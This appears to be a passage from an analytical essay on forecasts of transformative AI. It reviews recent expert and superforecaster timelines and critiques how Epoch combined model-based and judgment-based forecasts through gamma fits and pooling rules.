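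AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. More than 1,000 took part, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

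A newer panel gives later dates than Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) from April and May 2026. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and be on sale for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked panellists how likely it was that most of them would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and in what year they would agree if they did.

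The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with 2047 as the year. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), and their unconditional median falls in the late 2050s. This is approximate because it combines medians of separate answers. The superforecasters' median year was 14 years later than the experts' in 2022 and is now slightly earlier, although the panels and definitions differ.

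LEAP's experts also forecast how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, a question closer to Karnofsky's loose definition of transformative AI. On average, they gave a 24% chance to an impact on the scale of agriculture and another 11% to one on the scale of the rise of humans. The combined 35% is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that their other answers imply.

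The earliest recent dates come from the AI Futures Project. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This milestone is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all judged that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

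Lifland and colleagues' main reason for the new forecast was an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Even in their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had had less than a 4% chance. Such a surprise is a good reason to expect AI sooner, but also a reason to trust the model less. Part of the new forecast comes from keeping only the model's runs that match the speed-up. Several simpler extrapolations, most of which give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, provide some support that doesn't depend on the full model.

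### Which forecasters did well

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast a top score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The top score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

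Todd gave two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Superforecasters may have given the old trend even more weight than he did, because assuming that an unusual trend will fade usually works on geopolitical questions.

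This is a reason to give less weight to a general track record when the question is about AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* had already warned that there was little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy carries over to technical subjects or long-range forecasts. Forecasters with good track records also disagreed on the date. Within three months of each other, Samotsvety gave a median of 2043 and the tournament's superforecasters gave 2060.

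Todd's scoring is weaker evidence about which timeline is right. It covers a single period of fast progress, in which anyone inclined to high forecasts would have scored well. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that question is the closest to the economic meaning of transformative AI. Forecasters who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still differ by decades on how soon AI that scores that well will change the economy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people with later dates.

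### The case for longer timelines

The best current arguments for later dates rest on that disagreement. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, shortened his timeline by about a year but still saw a real chance that AI would not take off until the mid-2030s. AI does best at tasks with clear specifications and automatic checks, such as coding, because developers can reward a model every time it succeeds. Nobody outside the companies knows how much this training improves performance on messier work. AI systems that managed a real café and a shop in experiments did badly, though better than earlier systems. There is no good measure of whether the gap in performance between clearly specified and messy tasks is closing.

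Wiblin also thought that current systems might lack abilities that are hard to train, such as original insight and learning from few examples. When he said this in July, he was a little surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics. The autumn results weaken his point about insight, at least where a proof can be checked, but they are little evidence either way on learning from few examples.

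He also argued that a company could automate its whole research staff and only double its rate of progress, because experiments would still have to wait for computing power. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has already doubled with people still doing much of the research, full automation should speed it up by more than that. But the shortage of computing power could become a limit. AI companies have been expanding partly by taking chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones and games consoles. Wiblin expected that by 2030 they would be using so much of the world's production that computing power for training could no longer grow at its present rate.

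## How the forecasts were weighted and combined, and the criticisms

Eight members of Epoch's staff rated every forecast. Epoch AI scaled each person's ratings to add up to 1 within each group, then averaged across the eight:

| Forecast | Average weight | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | |
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 |
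| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 |
| Insights-based model | 0.03 | 0–0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 0–0.07 |
| **Judgment** | | |
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 0.14–0.40 |
| Cotra | 0.17 | 0.05–0.47 |
| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 0.02–0.25 |
| AI Impacts survey | 0.08 | 0.01–0.18 |

All eight staff members gave more than half of their trust to biological anchors and semi-informative priors combined, and differed mainly in how they split it between the two. Whole brain emulation scored low because current AI progress has little to do with emulating brains, and because the model's projections of computing power had not come true. For the judgment-based forecasts, most staff knew and trusted Samotsvety and Metaculus as forecasters. Staff disagreed more about the AI Impacts survey, partly over its method.

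Epoch described its team as split between people who weighted inside and outside views equally and people who preferred the inside view. One respondent fits neither group, having put 0.79 of their weight on the three outside-view models. The eight weights for biological anchors average 0.52, but the printed average is 0.50. Those for phase transitions average 0.14, but the printed average is 0.16. The reason for the mismatch is unclear, but it changes the results below by less than one percentage point.

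Scaling the ratings hides how much the staff trusted the models overall. Someone who gives biological anchors a 60% chance of being essentially right and semi-informative priors a 30% chance ends up with the same relative weights as someone who gives them 6% and 3%, so the table doesn't show whether the staff thought any of these models was likely to be right.

### From a few points to one curve

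A forecast usually comes as a few points. To combine forecasts at every year, Epoch first fitted a gamma distribution to each one. This is a standard distribution for waiting times, with a long tail to the right. The probability that the event has happened within *t* years of the starting date is

*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(*t*/*θ*) *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*) d*x*

where *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it over more or fewer years, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Fitting means choosing the *k* and *θ* that bring the curve closest to the stated points.

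Epoch took its curve-fitting method from the AI Impacts surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three points by minimising the squared errors, then took a simple average of the curves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* did the same with the 2023 survey. Epoch kept the fitting but chose its own pooling rule for each group.

For the models it used a linear average of probabilities, which means multiplying each model's probability by its weight and adding the results. The justification is the law of total probability. If exactly one model's assumptions are true, then

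P(TAI) = P(model 1 is right) × P(TAI if model 1 is right) + P(model 2 is right) × P(TAI if model 2 is right) + …

and the weights stand in for the chance that each model is right.

For the judgments it used the geometric mean of odds. A probability *p* has odds *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so 60% is odds of 1.5. The pooled odds are

*o* = *o*₁^*w*₁ × *o*₂^*w*₂ × … × *o*ₙ^*w*ₙ

and the pooled probability is *o*/(1 + *o*). Epoch's reason was that people who have weighed everything they know hold different pieces of information, which forecasters' best practice is to combine this way. The rule has a neat property. If new evidence multiplies everybody's odds by the same factor *L*, the pooled odds also go up by a factor of *L*, because the weights add up to 1. So it makes no difference whether the group pools first and updates afterwards or the other way round. A linear average doesn't have this property.

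The two rules also treat extreme forecasts differently. Tom Adamczewski, in his analysis for AI Impacts, compared pooling 1% and 10% with pooling 0.1% and 10%. The linear average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. The geometric mean's greater sensitivity is an advantage if the person who said 0.1% knows something the other forecaster doesn't, and a drawback if they are merely overconfident.

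*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear average even for experts' forecasts. Suppose one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and you think each is equally likely to be right. If you would adopt the right expert's number once you learned who it was, your probability now should be the average, 5.5%.

Epoch's reason for treating models differently is sound in principle, but it doesn't apply very well to its five models. More than one of them could be roughly right, or all could be wrong. Davidson's semi-informative priors model isn't a rival account of how AI will develop, since he deliberately left out most of the evidence that Cotra used. A weight of 0.28 on his model is hard to interpret as a 28% chance that it is true and hers is false.

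The published aggregates were:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% | Median | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2032 | 2089 | 3022 |
| Judgment | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2025 | 2045 | 2107 |

### Checking the arithmetic

The calculations from here on are not Epoch's, except where the text says so. They apply its rules to the rounded probabilities and weights that it printed. For the models in 2050, the linear average is

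0.50 × 47% + 0.28 × 11% + 0.16 × 8% + 0.03 × 25% + 0.03 × 8% ≈ 29%

which is close to the published 27%. For the judgments, the odds in 2050 are 1.50 for Samotsvety, 1.70 for Metaculus, 1.50 for Cotra, 0.79 for Karnofsky and 0.67 for the AI Impacts survey. Pooling them gives

1.50^0.40 × 1.70^0.23 × 1.50^0.17 × 0.79^0.12 × 0.67^0.08 ≈ 1.34

and 1.34/2.34 is 57%, the published figure.

For the models' 2030 figure, the same calculation gives 6.3%, but Epoch published 8%. Rounding can't explain the difference. One model has 8% for 2030 and the other four have between 1% and 6%, so the average could be 8% only if that one model had all the weight. The likely explanation is that Epoch averaged the fitted curves, and that some of them run above the stated points in the early years. For 2100, the calculation gives 51%, and Epoch published 54%.

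These gaps in probability are small, but they shift the median date by years because the pooled curve rises by only about half a percentage point a year in the second half of the century. A difference of three points moves the median by five years or more. The printed figures would put the median in the 2090s rather than in 2089.

One row of the table is also inconsistent. It lists "Phase transitions" as giving a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2042 but only 8% by 2050, and a cumulative probability can't fall over time. One number probably comes from the source and the other from an interpolated curve that doesn't pass through it.

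### Weights or pooling rule?

The review warns that the models' aggregate is sensitive to the staff's weights and "even more so to choice of aggregation methodology". Up to 2100 the printed figures don't bear this out:

| How the five models are combined | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average, average weights | 29% | 51% |
| Linear average, most outside-view respondent | 16% | 33% |
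| Linear average, most inside-view respondent | 41% | 69% |
| Geometric mean of odds, average weights | 24% | 51% |

The estimated probability of transformative AI by 2050 changes by 25 percentage points between one staff member's weights and another's, and by five between pooling rules. The choice of pooling rule does not change the estimate for 2100.

The claim looks better for later dates. If, some centuries from now, the two inside-view models have reached 99.9% and the three outside-view models are at 40%, the linear average is 72%, since nearly half the weight is still on the models at 40%. The geometric mean of odds is 97%, because odds of 999 to 1 dominate the result. The date at which the pool reaches 90% therefore depends heavily on the rule. It also depends on how gamma curves behave hundreds of years beyond anything the models' builders wrote down, which is a good reason to ignore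 the published date of 3022.

Other rules for combining the forecasts would change the result more readily. A weighted median orders the models' probabilities and takes the one at the halfway point of the weights. For 2050, exactly half of the average weight falls on probabilities below 47%, so a slight increase in the weight on biological anchors would make the combined probability 47%, that model's own figure, and the pooled median year 2052. Epoch's claim is fair if it covers rules like this one, but not if it is only about the choice between the two rules Epoch used.

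The combined judgment-based forecast changes little with the choice of weights or averaging method. The probability for 2050 stays between 54% and 59% across the eight respondents' weights, and a linear average also gives 57%. Epoch said to expect this from forecasts that lie closer together.

Past forecasts on shorter-term questions also suggest that weights deserve more attention than the averaging method. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, giving recent predictions more weight cut the Brier score of the average probability from 0.138 to 0.122 (lower is better). Switching from that weighted average to the weighted geometric mean of odds cut it only to 0.116. Some of that second gain may come from the geometric mean's more extreme probabilities, which help when forecasters are underconfident, as Metaculus users were before 2020. Nobody knows whether people forecasting AGI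 decades ahead are underconfident.

### Why not average the years?

Epoch was right to average the models' probabilities rather than their median dates, because one very late median can greatly shift an average of dates. The models' medians are 2052, 2064, two dates after 2100 and one, from the insights-based model, after 3000. Even if "after 2100" means 2100 and "after 3000" means 3000, the weighted average of the dates is 2102, which is later than Epoch's 2089. If the insights-based model's median is the year 10,000, the average moves two centuries later, to 2312. That model has only 3% of the weight, so it can't move any year's figure by more than three percentage points in a linear average of probabilities.

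The same problem appears in real survey answers. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because an answer can be thousands of years too late but only a few years too early. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had no such limit. According to AI Impacts, the median answer for when there would be a 50% chance of machines being able to do every occupation was 70 years away, and the mean was 784,000 years.

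An answer of "never" is even harder to average, because it has no year. Two of Samotsvety's eight forecasters thought a catastrophe might well prevent AGI from ever arriving, so their probabilities never reach 90%. The team's average year for reaching 90%, 2164, covers only the other six. Leaving out the two most doubtful forecasters made that date earlier than the whole group's views would justify.

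### What the gamma curve does to a forecast

Adamczewski tested the fitting step on the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Grilo (2025) dates this analysis to 16 December 2024 in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can generally pass through two points but not three. Most of the fits were acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor. In the worst fits, the curve passes through two of a respondent's points and misses the third. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%.

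He attributed the worst misses to the squared-error criterion, which treats a gap of five percentage points the same at 50% as at 99%, though the gap represents a much bigger difference in belief near certainty. He tried a criterion called log loss, which avoids this problem, and more flexible curves that pass through every point. Neither change made much difference once he averaged all the respondents.

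The pooling rule, by contrast, had a large effect. The median of the respondents' probabilities is lower than the mean in the early years and higher in the late ones, so it makes the aggregate look more confident. He preferred the median, but with very low confidence. He couldn't use the geometric mean of odds, Epoch's rule for judgments, because in almost every year some respondents' curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single such value makes the result 0% or 100%. Capping the extremes avoids that, but the result then depends on the cap. With the cap at roughly 10% and 90%, the geometric mean was about the same as the plain average.

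The gamma fit may have distorted the results of Epoch's review. The AI Impacts survey had more than 1,700 answers to the question about tasks, and errors in that many curves can largely cancel out. Errors were less likely to cancel out in Epoch's review, which had only five curves in each group, one of them carrying 40% or 50% of the weight.

Samotsvety's forecast, which received the 40% weight, rose when it was fitted to curves. The team had published its eight members' answers, and their geometric mean of odds for AGI by 2100 was 82%. David Atkinson, who co-wrote the review, fitted a gamma curve to each member's answers and pooled the curves by the same rule. He got 89%, so the whole increase comes from the fitting. Only two of the eight members had given a figure that high. The refitted forecast also reaches 10% in 2024, a year before the earliest date that any member gave. Atkinson described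 the results as pretty similar to the original, and the medians are close (2043 against 2041). But a gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that AGI may never arrive. Using 82% instead of 89% lowers Epoch's pooled judgment for 2100 from 88% to 85%.

A reader caught a related mistake in the first version. Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%, but Epoch had fitted his curve to exactly 10%, which made the curve too low. In response, Epoch dropped that figure, refitted the curve to his other two points and added a warning about the extrapolation.

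The new curve probably errs in the other direction, reaching 10% as early as 2024. That early date comes mostly from the curve's shape, since the two points it was fitted to are both later. Using 8% for 2030 instead of the fitted 24% would lower the pooled figure for that year from 24% to 21%.

### Overlapping sources

Lizka wanted to know how independent the forecasts were. Sevilla thanked Lizka but did not answer the question. Another reader suspected a severe echo chamber, writing that Cotra and Karnofsky had influenced each other through conversation and that Metaculus and Samotsvety had already taken the models into account, especially biological anchors. This reader therefore gave much more weight to full outside views such as semi-informative priors.

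The forecasts overlap, and Epoch's weights include no explicit correction for this. The overlap also runs in both directions, since some of Samotsvety's forecasters still gave substantial weight to semi-informative priors.

The damage is limited, though, because both of Epoch's rules are averages. If five people copy the same forecast, the average is that forecast and no more extreme. But the shared source gets more weight than the table shows, and the medians between 2039 and 2060 look like five independent confirmations when there may be only two or three. The reader's remedy goes further than the complaint supports. An echo chamber is a reason to trust agreement less, but it doesn't show which way the shared view is wrong, and the biological anchors forecast turned out to be too slow.

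### Separate routes to the same result

Daniel_Eth, another reader, questioned whether a linear average made sense for brain emulation, which is a different route to transformative AI from the one the other models are meant to forecast. Sevilla wasn't sure he followed, and asked whether the point was that emulation is an alternative to the other routes. He also noted that many of the other models, such as the outside-view ones, implicitly include emulation. Daniel_Eth confirmed that this was basically his point, and the exchange ended there.

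The objection is correct as logic. When either of two routes is enough, a second route can only raise the probability, whereas averaging in a slow second route lowers it. Take the other four models' pooled 50% by 2100 and the emulation model's 88%. If the routes are independent and both figures are right, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.88) = 94%

In practice it changes almost nothing for Epoch, whose staff barely believed the emulation model. If the model has a 3% chance of being right, the combined figure is about 51%, the same as the linear average. If it has a 20% chance, the combined figure is 59%. Sevilla's reply is also partly right, because a base rate for AGI by any means already includes emulation, so adding emulation separately would count it twice.

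### The missing weight between the groups

On 5 February 2023, Vasco Grilo pointed out that the two medians, 2089 and 2045, are 44 years apart, and asked whether the authors had thought about how much weight each group should get. He also gave the midpoint of the two dates, 2067, but nobody replied.

For the reasons above, it is better to average the probabilities than the dates. Equal weights give 42% by 2050 and 71% by 2100, with a median of about 2060. It is harder to say whether the weights should be equal. Epoch compared the models to a prior and the judgments to a posterior. Taken literally, this means the two shouldn't be averaged at all, because a posterior already contains the prior, and anyone who trusts the judges should use 2045 and give the models no further weight. But if the judges neglected the outside-view models, or never looked at them, giving the models some weight corrects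 an omission. The surveyed researchers mostly answered without consulting a model, while Samotsvety's forecasters had considered semi-informative priors and moved away from them. The right weight for the models probably differs from judge to judge, and a single weight for the whole group would hide those differences.
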